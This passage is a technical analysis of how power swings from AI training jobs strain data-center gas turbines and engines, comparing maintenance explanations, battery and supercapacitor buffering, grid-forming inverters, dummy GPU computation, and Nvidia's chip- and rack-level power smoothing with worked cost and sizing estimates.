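The most visible change is the move to more, smaller machines. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 piston engines of 4.25 MW each, and xAI has a permit for 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW in Southaven, Mississippi. Google is installing 930 MW of turbines derived from jet engines at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas. Holbrook and colleagues attribute the shift toward engines mostly to supply, because the main turbine makers are sold out into the next decade. Power swings may have influenced these choices, though the orders don't prove it.

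Smaller machines limit how much power is lost when one fails, but they don't reduce the strain of a load swing that all of them share. If a 1 GW plant takes a 500 MW step, each machine takes a step of half its rating, whether the plant has five units or 500. A large fleet also needs more mechanics. Caterpillar's illustrative schedule calls for a first major service after 20,000 hours, or a little over two years of continuous use. On that schedule, 500 engines would need more than 200 services a year, or about four a week.

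Keeping spare generators running reduces the strain but is expensive. With 1.25 GW of generation online instead of 1 GW, the same 500 MW step is 40% of the plant's rating, and the frequency changes by 2.4 Hz per second. Holbrook and colleagues put the typical cost of an off-grid plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, so a quarter more generation could cost over $1 billion. Turbines at part load also burn more fuel per unit of electricity.

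Running spare turbines to steady the frequency can also conflict with clean-air rules. The low-emission combustors in modern turbines work properly only above about half load, or 35% with upgrades. Below that, the controls change the flame and emissions jump. At every pause, the example campus's turbines fall to exactly half load with 1 GW of turbines running, and to 40% with 1.25 GW. The spares would therefore push the whole fleet into the high-emission range several times a minute, unless the owner pays for the upgrades.

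Permitting also depends on a plant's capacity, because regulators start from what the plant would emit at full output all year. Project Jupiter's developer first applied to use turbines and proposed operating limits that would keep one of its two plants 1.1 tons a year below a federal threshold of 250 tons. New Mexico's regulator judged limits so close to the threshold unenforceable. The developer lowered them, received more than 7,000 public comments, and switched to fuel cells in April 2026. Power swings do not appear to have influenced the switch.

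Some buyers are accepting lower reliability instead of paying for more reserve. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects that plan for only 99% or 99.9% availability until they connect to the grid. Microsoft says its grid-connected Fairwater site in Atlanta can reach 99.99% without on-site generation. The 99.999% target once attributed to Kilby therefore looks unusually strict, even for Microsoft.

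Developers can also buy inertia separately. A synchronous condenser is a generator without an engine. It spins freely, resists changes in frequency and supplies current during a short circuit. A flywheel adds more spinning mass. For the example campus with its turbines held at 750 MW, the combined inertia constant would have to rise from 5 to 12.5 seconds to keep the frequency within 1.5 Hz of its target. The added machines would need one and a half times the inertia of the generators and would constantly draw some power to keep spinning. Even then, the frequency would swing to its limit every few seconds, so flywheels of this kind suit short jolts better than five-second pauses. Holbrook and colleagues describe competition between these flywheels and batteries for this business.

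All of these machines need a shared control system that divides each load change among them. Without it, the generators with the fastest governors take the largest share of each change and wear out first, and neighboring units can counteract each other's corrections. The control hardware costs little compared with the engines. Most of the expense is the time engineers spend modeling the whole plant and testing how it behaves when a large unit trips.

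The change with the lowest equipment cost is to limit how fast the computing load can rise or fall. Ghosh and colleagues point out that operators can now set a minimum power level and a maximum ramp rate on the GPUs. To match the normal ramp rate of small turbines, the example campus would have to spread its 500 MW change over three to five minutes. Since each pause lasts five seconds, the GPUs would in practice have to stay near full power throughout, which would raise the site's electricity use by up to a third.

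### The maintenance explanation

Turbines also fail because people run them badly. Latitude Media's October 28, 2026 newsletter, *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*, reported that more and more data center developers were calling power companies and construction contractors about broken gas turbines. The developers needed help because they had no operating and maintenance expertise of their own.

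Lack of expertise is a weaker alternative to the power-swing explanation than it first appears. Catherine Boudreau, who wrote the item, gives it as the reason developers call for help, not as the reason the turbines broke. She adds that such problems often stem from the rapid fluctuations of AI workloads. Her account of the calls also rests on "stories" from unnamed people.

Others point more directly to a lack of expertise. Executives quoted by Bisnow, a real estate publication, said that gas plants are difficult to run reliably and need experienced workers and a steady supply of parts, which most data center firms lack. Sheldon Kimber, whose power company Intersect belongs to Google, told Latitude Media that the number of inexperienced teams entering the business was "absolutely absurd", though he competes with those teams. Jon Parrella told Latitude Media that the industry also needs mechanics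 who know how to maintain gas engines. His comment is stronger evidence because he sells storage and would gain if everyone blamed the power swings.

Latitude Media mentions two failures beyond those in Malik's article. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe had technical problems with backup gas turbines and cooling equipment. If the turbines served only as backup, they would have spent little time carrying the training load, which makes fatigue from power swings less likely. Latitude Media also cites a report by the television station WUSA9 that a Vantage data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, had a critical power failure at its gas turbine plant in the summer of 2026 and ran on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours. Latitude Media gives no cause for either failure, so neither settles whether power swings were responsible.

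Examining the broken parts could distinguish between the two explanations. According to Hossain and colleagues, twisting puts the greatest tension on a shaft at 45 degrees to its axis, so a crack from torsional fatigue tends to spiral. Misalignment or a worn bearing bends the shaft instead, so the crack tends to run straight across. Dirty oil and overheating leave different marks. Investigators would also need power records with many samples per second to see whether the load fluctuated near one of the machine's natural frequencies.

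The engine's age also helps narrow down the cause of a failure. An engine that breaks in its first year has not reached Caterpillar's 20,000-hour service, so a skipped overhaul can't be the cause, but careless installation or neglected oil changes could be. Power swings could still be involved in either case. Several of Malik's sources said that developers in a hurry install too little stabilizing equipment. In such a case, the swings would crack the metal, and inexperience would explain why nobody prevented it. An experienced team would probably have commissioned a study of the shaft before connecting a training cluster to it.

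The most convincing evidence would come from comparing many engines rather than studying one. Engine makers and their service contractors maintain identical models at factories, ordinary data centers and AI training sites. If engines maintained by the same crews fail more often at training sites, and the difference shrinks at sites that smooth their load, the power swings are causing the failures. If failure rates depend on the crew instead, developers need mechanics more than new equipment.

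## Batteries and power electronics between the generators and the servers

A site can avoid most of this strain on its generators by putting a large battery between them and the servers. The battery discharges when the servers draw more power than their average and charges when they draw less, which keeps demand on the generators nearly steady.

Most data centers already own large batteries for backup power. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps its batteries full and takes over within milliseconds when the grid fails, until backup generators start. These batteries may discharge for only a few minutes a year. According to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), typical UPS batteries store only minutes of power and are not meant for sustained, repeated smoothing. A full battery also cannot absorb surplus power, so a battery used for smoothing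 has to stay near half charge.

### Sizing a battery for the one-gigawatt campus

To hold the example campus at its 750 MW average, a battery must deliver 250 MW for five seconds and then absorb 250 MW for five seconds. Each half-cycle moves

$$250\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5\ \text{s}}{3600\ \text{s/h}} \approx 0.35\ \text{MWh}$$

One Tesla Megapack, a battery about the size of a shipping container, can store more than ten times this much energy. But the campus repeats the cycle 8,640 times a day, so the battery discharges about 3,000 MWh daily, a sixth of the campus's consumption. If each round trip loses a tenth of the energy, the battery system continuously gives off about 14 MW of heat.

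The size of this battery depends on the power it must handle, because ordinary lithium cells cannot discharge fully in a few seconds. A 250 MW battery that can run for 15 minutes stores 62.5 MWh, and one that can run for an hour stores 250 MWh. Both store far more energy than a single swing requires.

A crash is harder to handle than the regular power swings. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows the power trace of a 40 MW cluster where a fault made the load fall at 193.7 MW per second. The paper gives the ramp rate of a modern 200 MW gas turbine as 0.5 MW per second.

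Suppose the training job on the example campus fails while the turbines are producing 750 MW, and the load drops to 200 MW. The battery would at first have to absorb 550 MW, more than twice its normal 250 MW. If the turbines reduce their output by 125 MW a minute, which is typical of small machines, they need 4.4 minutes to match the load, and the battery takes in about 20 MWh. A half-full 62.5 MWh battery has room for that energy, but its power electronics could not accept it fast enough. The operator would need larger converters or another way to deal with the surplus, such as shutting down turbines.

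### How fast the batteries would wear out

Manufacturers usually describe battery life in full cycles. The 3,000 MWh a day equals 12 full cycles for the 250 MWh battery and 48 for the 62.5 MWh one. A grid battery that charges and discharges fully once a day for 20 years completes 7,300 cycles. The campus would reach that number in 20 months with the larger battery and in five months with the smaller one.

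That calculation is too pessimistic if shallow cycles do less damage per unit of energy, and there is good evidence that they do. *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets* (2017) describes a lithium cell with a nickel-manganese-cobalt cathode that lasts 500 cycles when fully discharged but more than 50,000 when each cycle uses a tenth of its capacity. The shallow cycles let it deliver ten times as much energy over its life. If the same pattern held at even smaller depths, the number of cycles would be

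$$N = \frac{500}{d^2}$$

where d is the share of the capacity that each cycle uses. On the example campus d is only 0.14% for the larger battery and 0.56% for the smaller one. The formula then gives 82 years and five years. These depths are far outside the range of the data, and chemical aging would end the larger battery's life long before 82 years.

*EasyRider*, which tests a battery inside the power supply of a server rack, gives a second estimate. Its aging model for lithium-iron-phosphate cells predicts about 60 years of life at an average rate of 0.05C and about ten years at 0.26C. (At 1C, a battery charges or discharges its whole capacity in an hour.) If these rates count both charging and discharging, the predictions correspond to lifetimes of 11,000–13,000 full cycles. The table applies this range to the example campus.

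| Battery | Full cycles a day | Life at 7,300 full cycles | Life at the *EasyRider* total | Life by the depth formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 MWh | 48 | 5 months | 8–9 months | 5 years |
| 250 MWh | 12 | 20 months | About 3 years | Limited by age, not cycling |
| 1,000 MWh | 3 | 6.7 years | 10–12 years | Limited by age, not cycling |

The estimates for the smaller batteries differ too widely to be of much use to a buyer. The estimate for the 1,000 MWh battery is more reliable because that battery would run at 0.25C, within the range that *EasyRider* modeled. The smaller two would run continuously at 1C and 4C, where heat is a bigger problem. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists battery wear under irregular AI loads among the field's unsolved research problems.

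ON.energy's *Perfect Power for AI Factories* (2026), a presentation to a working group at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, advertises 20-year warranties on major components of the company's batteries but doesn't specify how much energy the batteries may deliver in that time. Battery warranties often cap that amount, and 12 full cycles a day would quickly exceed most caps.

### Batteries that lasted only weeks

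These estimates make Malik's report that some smoothing batteries needed replacement within months plausible, at least for small batteries under harsh loads. Ordinary cycling does not easily explain replacement within weeks, which she also mentioned. The example campus would use up 12,000 full cycles in six weeks only if its battery held about 10 MWh and ran at 24C, a rate few lithium cells could sustain.

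Heat could explain such an early failure, because an overheated battery can fail long before its cycle limit. Poor control of the charge level could also explain it. Small measurement errors and losses slowly push a smoothing battery toward full or empty, where it ages faster and can no longer absorb or supply a swing. The *EasyRider* prototype drifted from half charge to 62% within a few hours when its developers left the correcting software off. With the software on, it returned to half charge in about 20 minutes.

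Another possibility is that some of these batteries were backup batteries. *Electrical considerations with large AI compute* (Bizo, 2025), a report for the Uptime Institute, describes how power peaks could reach such batteries. A rack of Nvidia GB200 chips with a maximum rating of 132 kilowatts can jump from 60 or 70 kilowatts to more than 150. If an operator sizes the UPS to the rating, the peaks overload it and some may reach the battery. In the worst cases the overloads happen millions of times a year, and manufacturers don't test components for overloads that recur so regularly.

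Panel Builder & Systems Integrator's *AI-Tolerant UPSs*, which promotes Schneider Electric's products, says that sealed lead-acid batteries struggle with rapid load changes above 110% of the rated load, while lithium-ion batteries cope. The vendor has a commercial interest in selling lithium-ion batteries, but a building manager's bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2024) also warns that frequent cycling shortens a UPS battery's life.

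This explanation doesn't fit Malik's wording well, since she refers to batteries installed for smoothing. But neither she nor the Uptime Institute's consultant gives the chemistry or size of a battery that failed. The report is therefore good evidence that some operators bought or ran the wrong batteries for the job, but it doesn't show that a large, well-cooled lithium battery would fail in the same way.

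### Supercapacitors, flywheels and flow batteries

A battery can also react too late. Ghosh and colleagues put the response time of lithium systems at about 100 milliseconds. During that delay, the example campus's generators would face the full 500 MW step, and this would happen 17,280 times a day. Each step could move the generators' frequency by 0.3 Hz and jolt their shafts.

Covering the delay takes very little energy. Supplying 500 MW for a tenth of a second takes 14 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a home battery stores, but delivering it that fast is difficult. Supercapacitors suit this task because they store charge on the surface of their electrodes instead of through a chemical reaction, so they respond almost at once and barely wear out.

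Several research groups combine batteries with supercapacitors. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) splits the load signal by frequency, so that a battery handles the slow part, which contains most of the energy, and a supercapacitor handles the fast part. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing* (2026) adds a control that targets the frequencies at which the local grid tends to oscillate. The control doesn't need a load forecast, which is useful because nobody can predict when a training job will crash.

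| Technology | Speed | How long it can deliver full power | Wear from constant cycling | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium battery | About 100 milliseconds | Minutes to hours | Depends on depth, rate and heat | About $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025 |
| Supercapacitor | Milliseconds | Seconds | Very low | High for the energy stored, low for the power |
| Flywheel | Milliseconds | Seconds to a few minutes | Low, mostly in bearings | High for the energy stored |
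| Flow battery | Fast while its pumps run | Hours | Low, even with deep cycles | Usually higher than lithium |

The lithium price is Mohammadi and colleagues' worldwide figure for stationary storage, $169 in 2020. Speed and wear vary by product, so the rest of the table is a rough guide.

Supercapacitors or flywheels alone could be enough for the regular five-second swing, which takes only 0.35 MWh. They could not absorb the 20 MWh from a crashed job at any reasonable price. The 58 MW installation that Holbrook and colleagues cite has less than a quarter of the 250 MW the example needs. Flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid, can cycle deeply for many years, but the part that produces power is expensive, and a campus that needs 250 MW for five seconds has little use for hours of storage.

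Bizo reported in June 2025 that equipment makers were investigating supercapacitors, new battery chemistries and flywheels for this purpose. Lithium batteries start with an advantage because factories already produce them in huge volumes and because the same battery can serve as backup.

### Grid-forming inverters and solid-state transformers

A battery supplies direct current, so it needs an inverter to produce the alternating current the rest of the site uses. Most inverters are grid-following, which means they measure the voltage other machines create and feed in current to match. They need that voltage to be stable, and they respond to a load change only after measuring it.

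A grid-forming inverter creates the voltage itself. When the load jumps, more current flows out of the inverter immediately, before any software has calculated a response. The controls then let the frequency sag slightly as the output rises, and other machines on the site respond to the sag by contributing power. Some versions also imitate the inertia of a spinning generator. On an off-grid campus, a battery with this kind of inverter could keep the servers running after a turbine trips. Replacing the output of a 200 MW turbine for ten minutes, while a spare starts, would take about 33 MWh.

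If the generators share wires with the battery, they would still take part of each sudden change in load. The current divides among all the sources according to the electrical resistance and reactance between them and the servers. Engineers have to adjust the controls so that the battery handles the fast changes and the turbines take over only slowly. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* calls the design of such controls an open challenge.

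ON.energy's "AI UPS" keeps the generators or grid off the wires that supply the servers. One set of converters changes all the campus's power to direct current, and a second set, after the battery, changes it back to alternating current. The generators or grid connect only to the first set, which the operator can program to change its draw slowly. The company argues that a battery installed in parallel always lags behind the load. This criticism is fair for grid-following batteries, but less so for grid-forming ones.

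On the example campus, an in-line system needs at least 1,000 MW of converters on the server side, plus spares, while a parallel battery needs 250 MW for the regular swings. The in-line system also loses some power even when the load is steady, about 23 MW if its two conversions together lose 3%.

Solid-state transformers could remove some of these conversions. An ordinary transformer changes the voltage with two coils around an iron core and passes every swing through. A solid-state transformer uses semiconductors to convert the current to a much higher frequency, which allows a far smaller core. It can also deliver direct current to the servers. Future racks will run on 400 or 800 volts of direct current, according to *EasyRider*, so a battery could connect to the same line without an inverter. The transformer can control a swing precisely, but it stores only enough energy for milliseconds,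 so absorbing a five-second swing still requires a battery.

### What suppliers have installed

The public record contains many more announcements than working systems.

| System | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Megapacks at Colossus 1, Memphis | 119 units, about 120 MW | Visible in satellite images from May 2026 |
| Tesla Megapacks at Colossus 2 | No reliable count | Deliveries reported in November 2025 |
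| ON.energy AI UPS, test unit | 3.2 MW | Tested from early 2026 |
| ON.energy AI UPS, unnamed Texas campus | More than 500 MW | Approved; commissioning planned from the second quarter of 2026 |
| ON.energy AI UPS at Crusoe campuses | 5 GW | Commissioning planned for 2026 and 2027 |
| Batteries at GW Ranch, West Texas | 1.8 GW | Planned |
| Heron Power's equipment for Nvidia servers | Unknown | In development |

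ON.energy has the most specific test result. In *Could a New Kind of Power Supply Help Make Data Centers Grid-Friendly?*, McDermott-Murphy (2026) reports that the company's unit handled surges from 30% to 100% of capacity, lasting between 10 milliseconds and one second, at a US national laboratory in Colorado. The laboratory's result supports the claim that the system is fast enough. The test has not yet shown how long the batteries last, but the unit will stay at the laboratory for at least two years.

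Crusoe's order is more than 1,500 times the size of the test unit. In *Why Crusoe chose ON.energy's medium-voltage AI UPS*, Chan and Hutzler (2026) explain that the battery stores the surplus when a workload drops from 100% to 30% and returns it when computing resumes. After a crash, the battery charges at a declining rate so that the load on the grid falls gradually. They also argue that a site with a parallel battery could satisfy the Texas rules and still have its servers knocked offline by ordinary voltage dips several times a year. Chan and Hutzler work for Crusoe, and they give projections rather than measurements from a running campus. The unnamed Texas site may be part of the same order.

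ON.energy also says that its AI UPS costs 75% less, after a US tax credit, than a conventional UPS plus a parallel battery. That comparison applies to developers who would otherwise buy both. The AI UPS might cost more than a conventional UPS alone.

### The batteries at Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is the most important case because it is one of the largest AI sites in operation and had no grid connection as of May 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site's computing equipment used 946 MW in August. Gaffney's *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* puts the capacity of the site's gas plant at about 1,775 MW in July.

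In November 2025, xAI posted that Megapacks were arriving on site. Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025) reported that the company planned to install more than $375 million worth. The following April, Fortune (2026) described rows of Megapacks being installed next to the gas turbines as part of a 1.2 GW off-grid plant. But Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, an inventory based on satellite images from May 13, lists batteries only at Colossus 1.

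The older counts don't resolve this. Teslarati reported a delivery of 168 Megapacks for Colossus 2, while Cleanview's timeline places 168 at Colossus 1 in May 2025. Some units may have moved between the sites, or one of the reports may name the wrong site.

Financial records confirm that xAI bought many Tesla Megapack batteries. Electrek's *SpaceX’s xAI just bought another $269M of Tesla Megapacks* uses a SpaceX stock filing to count about $1 billion of purchases from Tesla since 2024. The passage it quotes identifies only the $269 million from April 2026 as Megapacks, and the other sums cover all goods and services from Tesla. Cleanview puts the Megapack purchases in 2025 at $430 million, so the Megapack total seems to be at least $700 million.

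The batteries may be sufficient, depending on their version. If half of Colossus 2's computing load swung like the example campus's, smoothing it would take about 237 MW. Cleanview counts roughly 1 MW per Megapack at Colossus 1 today, and 168 units at that rating would fall short. But its timeline lists the earlier 168 units at 324 MW, which would be enough. The difference may arise because Tesla sells the Megapack in two-hour and four-hour versions.

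### Other suppliers

According to Fortune, Pacifico Energy plans to pair 1.8 GW of batteries with 7.65 GW of gas generation at GW Ranch, which still has no customer. In *Is AI's power problem becoming the US energy storage market's golden opportunity?*, an executive at the battery company Prevalon told Energy-Storage.news about planned data center batteries of 500–600 MW that could run for two hours. Gas turbines at those data centers would run at a fixed output while the batteries follow the load, as in the worked example but with much more storage.

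ABB has launched a larger version of its UPS that connects at 34,500 volts. ABB's *New 34.5kV HiPerGuard UPS* cites a safety and performance certification from UL Solutions, but such a certification doesn't show how the batteries hold up after a million shallow cycles.

The remaining companies have so far mostly described the problem. Heron Power has not finished its equipment, and Jon Parrella of TerraFlow does not name an installation in Malik's article. In November 2026, Brad Witter of Generac, a company best known for backup generators, argued for batteries and grid-forming inverters in an interview with Larson (2026), *Spiky AI Loads Are Forcing a Rethink of Data Center Power*.

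### Why new sites still have too little storage

Unnamed sources told Malik that hurried developers install too little of this equipment. There are good reasons to believe them, although some of these sources may sell the equipment.

The price of the batteries is probably not the main obstacle. At $108 per kilowatt-hour, 250 MWh of batteries would cost about $27 million. High-power converters and installation could raise the total to several times that, but it would still be a small part of the roughly $5 billion cost of an off-grid gas plant this size.

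Many developers may not have known that they needed energy storage. When Bizo asked the large equipment makers in 2025, they generally agreed that modern power equipment could handle AI fluctuations as long as the load stayed within the equipment's rating. Planners also routinely assume that servers will use 25–50% less than their rated power, because ordinary workloads rarely peak together. A campus designed on those assumptions in 2025 could easily have opened in 2026 without enough storage.

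A developer who builds a site before signing a tenant has to guess whether it will be used to train models or to answer users' questions with finished ones. The two uses create different electrical patterns, according to the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). *EasyRider* points out that a central battery also requires a forecast of the site's peak load at the start, while storage in the racks can grow with the number of servers.

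Developers have trouble specifying the right battery. Mohammadi and colleagues know of no software designed to simulate how an AI data center manages its energy, and they find little public research on whether a large site battery is cheaper than a UPS with high-power cells. Careful measurements and modeling could fill these gaps, but they take time, and a developer in a hurry to open has a strong incentive to connect the servers first and add batteries later.

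## Changes to chips, server racks and training software

A battery at the edge of a site protects the generators, but the transformers, cables and power supplies between the battery and the GPUs still carry every power swing. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have therefore tried to shrink the swings inside the servers. In an August 2025 paper, Choukse and colleagues examined software that gives GPUs extra work when they pause, power controls built into the GPU, and energy storage in the rack.

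### Measurements and grid targets

The team recorded a large training job on servers with Nvidia H100 GPUs. Most of the energy in the power fluctuations lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz, near the frequencies at which long transmission lines and neighboring generators tend to oscillate. GPUs can also exceed their rated maximum power for about 50 milliseconds, as long as their average over a second stays within it. The rack's power supplies normally keep these spikes from reaching the rest of the site.

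Choukse and colleagues then describe three limits a utility might set. These cover how many megawatts per second the load may rise or fall, how far it may fluctuate over shorter periods (the "dynamic power range"), and how much it may fluctuate at sensitive frequencies. In their example, fluctuations between 0.1 and 20 Hz may contain at most 20% of the energy in all the fluctuations. The numbers are illustrative, since each utility sets its own. They are concerned about a problem similar to one in January 2019, when an unstable power plant in Florida drove oscillations of about 200 MW until operators took it out of service. The example campus has larger swings, of 500 MW.

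A tiny ripple could break a limit expressed as a share, while a huge one could pass if enough of its energy fell outside the range. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) instead proposes limiting the size of each frequency component, so that the grid's own frequency stays within safe bounds. It also shows that ordinary (linear) smoothing leaves a load's basic frequency unchanged. After smoothing, the example campus's load would still fluctuate at 0.1 Hz, but by fewer megawatts.

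### Dummy computation

The quickest fix to deploy is software that makes a GPU do meaningless calculations while it waits for other GPUs. This fills the dips in power use and raises the average toward the peak.

Firefly, a program built by Choukse and colleagues, checks every millisecond how busy the GPU is. When activity drops below a preset level, it starts multiplying matrices, which can raise the GPU's power draw to its rated maximum. It can't rely on Nvidia's most reliable readings because they arrive only every 100 milliseconds, too infrequently to catch a swing that repeats 20 times a second. The GPU also has no separate activity counter for each program, so Firefly has to pause the multiplications now and then to check whether the real work has resumed.

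Firefly slowed training by less than 5% but tied up many CPU cores. A fault in its dummy work can also crash the training job, because the two share the GPU so closely. Cloud providers would need their customers' cooperation, since customers usually control the GPUs directly. The team considered filling the pauses with useful work instead, but saving and restoring that work each time would delay the smoothing and slow the main job.

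Meta chose a different design for its 150 MW data center, in which dummy calculations run all the time. Ardestani and colleagues rejected a trigger for these calculations because it would have required major changes to PyTorch, the software framework Meta uses to train its models, and because the site's power sensors were too slow. The program that runs the calculations times its own instructions. If they slow down, a sign that the training job needs the same circuits, the program stops using those circuits. It works only on data in the chip's registers, so it doesn't compete for memory.

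Meta's dummy-computation program can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. On a region-scale training cluster, it completely removed the training pulses from the power curve. This result is the best evidence that dummy computation works, because it comes from a production system rather than a simulation. An engineer can turn the program on with a single setting. An earlier Meta switch for dummy workloads was called "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup", according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (2025).

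Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a signal that may be a better trigger. The signal, called average elapsed time, shows within milliseconds whether a GPU is busy. If collecting it at scale takes few resources, it would remove one of Firefly's main drawbacks.

### What dummy computation costs

On the example campus, filling every 500 MW trough raises average power use by 250 MW, or about 2.2 terawatt-hours a year. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $110 million a year.

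This is an upper bound on the electricity bill at that price, because it assumes that the campus trains all year, spends half its time paused, and fills each trough to the top. More generally, if the load falls to L during pauses, the dummy work holds it at a floor F, and the GPUs compute for a share d of the time, the extra energy per year is

$$E = (F - L)\,(1-d)\times 8760\ \text{h}$$

The table applies this to the example campus and to a gentler version in which the GPUs compute for 80% of each cycle.

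| Floor, as a share of peak power | Remaining swing | Yearly cost, computing 50% of the time | Yearly cost, computing 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | $110 million | $44 million |
| 90% | 100 MW | $88 million | $35 million |
| 65% | 350 MW | $33 million | $13 million |

SemiAnalysis put the yearly energy expense at gigawatt scale in the tens of millions of dollars, which fits the 80% column.

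The slowdown may cost as much as the electricity. At Meta's ratio of GPUs to megawatts, a gigawatt campus would have about 550,000 GPUs, and a 3% slowdown would waste the equivalent of 16,500 of them. If each GPU costs $30,000 (an illustrative figure) and lasts five years, the loss is about $100 million a year. A developer who compares methods only by their electricity cost could therefore choose the wrong one.

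Malik reports that dummy computation has drawn criticism for wasting electricity while demand is surging, though she doesn't name the critics. The criticism is fair, since the 250 MW in the full example could supply about 190,000 homes, at the ratio reported for the Kilby plant. A campus with its own gas plant also has to burn more fuel to run dummy computation, which emits more carbon dioxide.

Breakdowns may cost more than dummy computation. Jason Hoffman, chief strategy officer of the data center company Switch, told Malik that the main cost of a premature breakdown is the revenue lost while expensive computers sit idle, rather than the broken part. Malik puts the lost revenue at thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars per minute. At $100,000 a minute, preventing about 18 hours of downtime a year would recover the full $110 million. At $10,000 a minute, it would take almost eight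 days. Nobody has published how much downtime dummy computation prevents.

A site battery wastes much less energy than dummy computation and lets the generators run at the 750 MW average instead of 1,000 MW. At about $5 billion per gigawatt, the typical cost of an off-grid plant, the extra 250 MW of generators could cost up to $1.25 billion, excluding reserve capacity. Dummy computation is a reasonable way to protect a campus's turbines until the batteries arrive, but it is an expensive permanent solution.

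### Power floors and ramp limits in the GPU

Nvidia built a similar function into the GB200, the Blackwell system that Meta uses. The chip's own power controller, rather than a separate program, keeps power from dropping too far or changing too fast. An operator chooses four settings:

- **Ramp-up rate:** how quickly power may rise.
- **Ramp-down rate:** how quickly it may fall.
- **Minimum power floor:** the level below which power may not drop while a job is running.
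- **Stop delay:** how long the GPU stays at the floor without real work before it begins to ramp down.

NVIDIA's developer guide, *Power Smoothing Information*, gives the ramp rates in watts per second and the floor as a percentage. The ramp rates must be small to suit a gas plant. If the example campus may change its load by only 125 MW a minute, a normal pace for small turbines, each GPU's share is about 4 watts per second. A cloud provider can load the settings from outside the customer's software, so this method avoids Firefly's cooperation problem.

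Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on GB200 GPUs with an artificial square-wave load and a floor at 65% of rated power. They then simulated a 90% floor on the power trace from the H100 training job, which raised energy use by 10.5%. This is close to the 8.9% that the formula above gives for the example campus with a 90% floor and an 80% computing share.

The GB200 can't keep its power draw completely steady. Its minimum can be set no higher than 90% of rated power, and its brief peaks can't be capped below 110%, which leaves a range of at least 20%. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the chip's controls could not meet that limit on their own. The smoothing feature also wears out, depending on how often the operator uses it and how much extra energy it burns. A counter in the GB200 tracks its remaining life. Choukse and colleagues call the expected lifespan reasonable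 next to a GPU's typical five years, but they want more experience from real training jobs.

Nvidia's next version, the GB300, controls power separately at the start and end of a job. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* (2025) describes a power cap that rises gradually when a job begins, and a "power burner" that keeps drawing power when GPU activity drops to idle. The burner switches off at once if the job resumes, and otherwise reduces power at a rate the grid can follow.

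Burning power is a good way to handle a crash because crashes are rare. In the earlier battery example, a failed job left the turbines with about 20 MWh of surplus energy while they slowed down. Burning it in the GPUs would cost about $1,000, whereas battery cells to hold it would cost about $2 million. This only works if the GPUs still have power and cooling, so it can't help when a fault in either caused the crash.

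### Energy storage in the rack

Capacitors in the rack's power supplies can smooth the load as a site battery does, without deliberately wasting energy. The rack then draws power more evenly and with a lower peak, and the training software doesn't have to change.

Choukse and colleagues favor putting energy storage in the rack rather than in the server or at site level. Storage farther upstream leaves more equipment exposed to the power swings. Site-level storage also loses its usual advantage, that servers peak at different times, because GPUs in one training job peak together. The rack already converts alternating current to the direct current that capacitors need. If the storage in one rack fails, the site's power curve barely changes.

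The main limit is how much energy the rack can store. With 550,000 GPUs, the example campus's swing is about 900 watts per GPU. Smoothing a five-second pause to the average takes 450 watts for five seconds, or roughly 2,300 joules per GPU. The GB300's power supplies store 65 joules per GPU, enough for 0.14 seconds at 450 watts, even though capacitors fill about half of their volume. The power supplies can therefore fully smooth an even square wave only if it repeats more than about 3.5 times a second, just above the range where Choukse and colleagues measured most of the energy.

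Smoothing slower power swings requires either a battery or help from the GPU. *EasyRider* combines a rack battery with a filter in a 10-kilowatt prototype that requires no dummy work from the GPU.

Based on their ratings of the separate methods, Choukse and colleagues recommend the second approach, which combines rack storage with controls in the GPU.

| Method | Reliability | Effect on training speed | Extra energy | Hardware and other costs | Ability to meet strict limits |
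|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy computation (Firefly) | Medium | Some slowdown | High | Medium | High |
| GPU floors and ramp limits | High | Some slowdown | High | Low | Medium |
| Rack storage | High | Little or none | Low | High | High |

Rack storage would handle the constant swings during training. The GPU controls would handle moments when the capacitors run empty, as well as starts and stops, which happen too rarely to justify sizing the capacitors for them. The GPU and the storage would have to exchange information about how much charge is left. The team also wants a fast monitoring system that detects dangerous frequencies and cuts power to part of the site if gentler measures fail. For larger deployments, they also advise adding site batteries.

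This advice is convincing because Microsoft buys the equipment and would pay for the wasted energy and the capacitors. But Nvidia co-wrote the paper and sells the resulting hardware.

### Nvidia's hardware from Blackwell to 2027

Nvidia's later servers follow the recommendation closely. The company gives these figures for each generation:

| System | Availability | Storage per GPU | Main change | Published peak reduction |
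|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | From 2024 | None in the original power supply | Floors, ramp limits, stop delay | None for the original power supply |
| GB300 | From 2025 | 65 joules | Capacitors, start-up cap, burner | Up to 30% |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Second half of 2026 | 400 joules | GPUs monitor the capacitors' charge | Up to 25% in current; about 20% in 50-millisecond power |
| Rubin Ultra in the Kyber rack | 2027 | No figure | 800-volt direct current | No figure |

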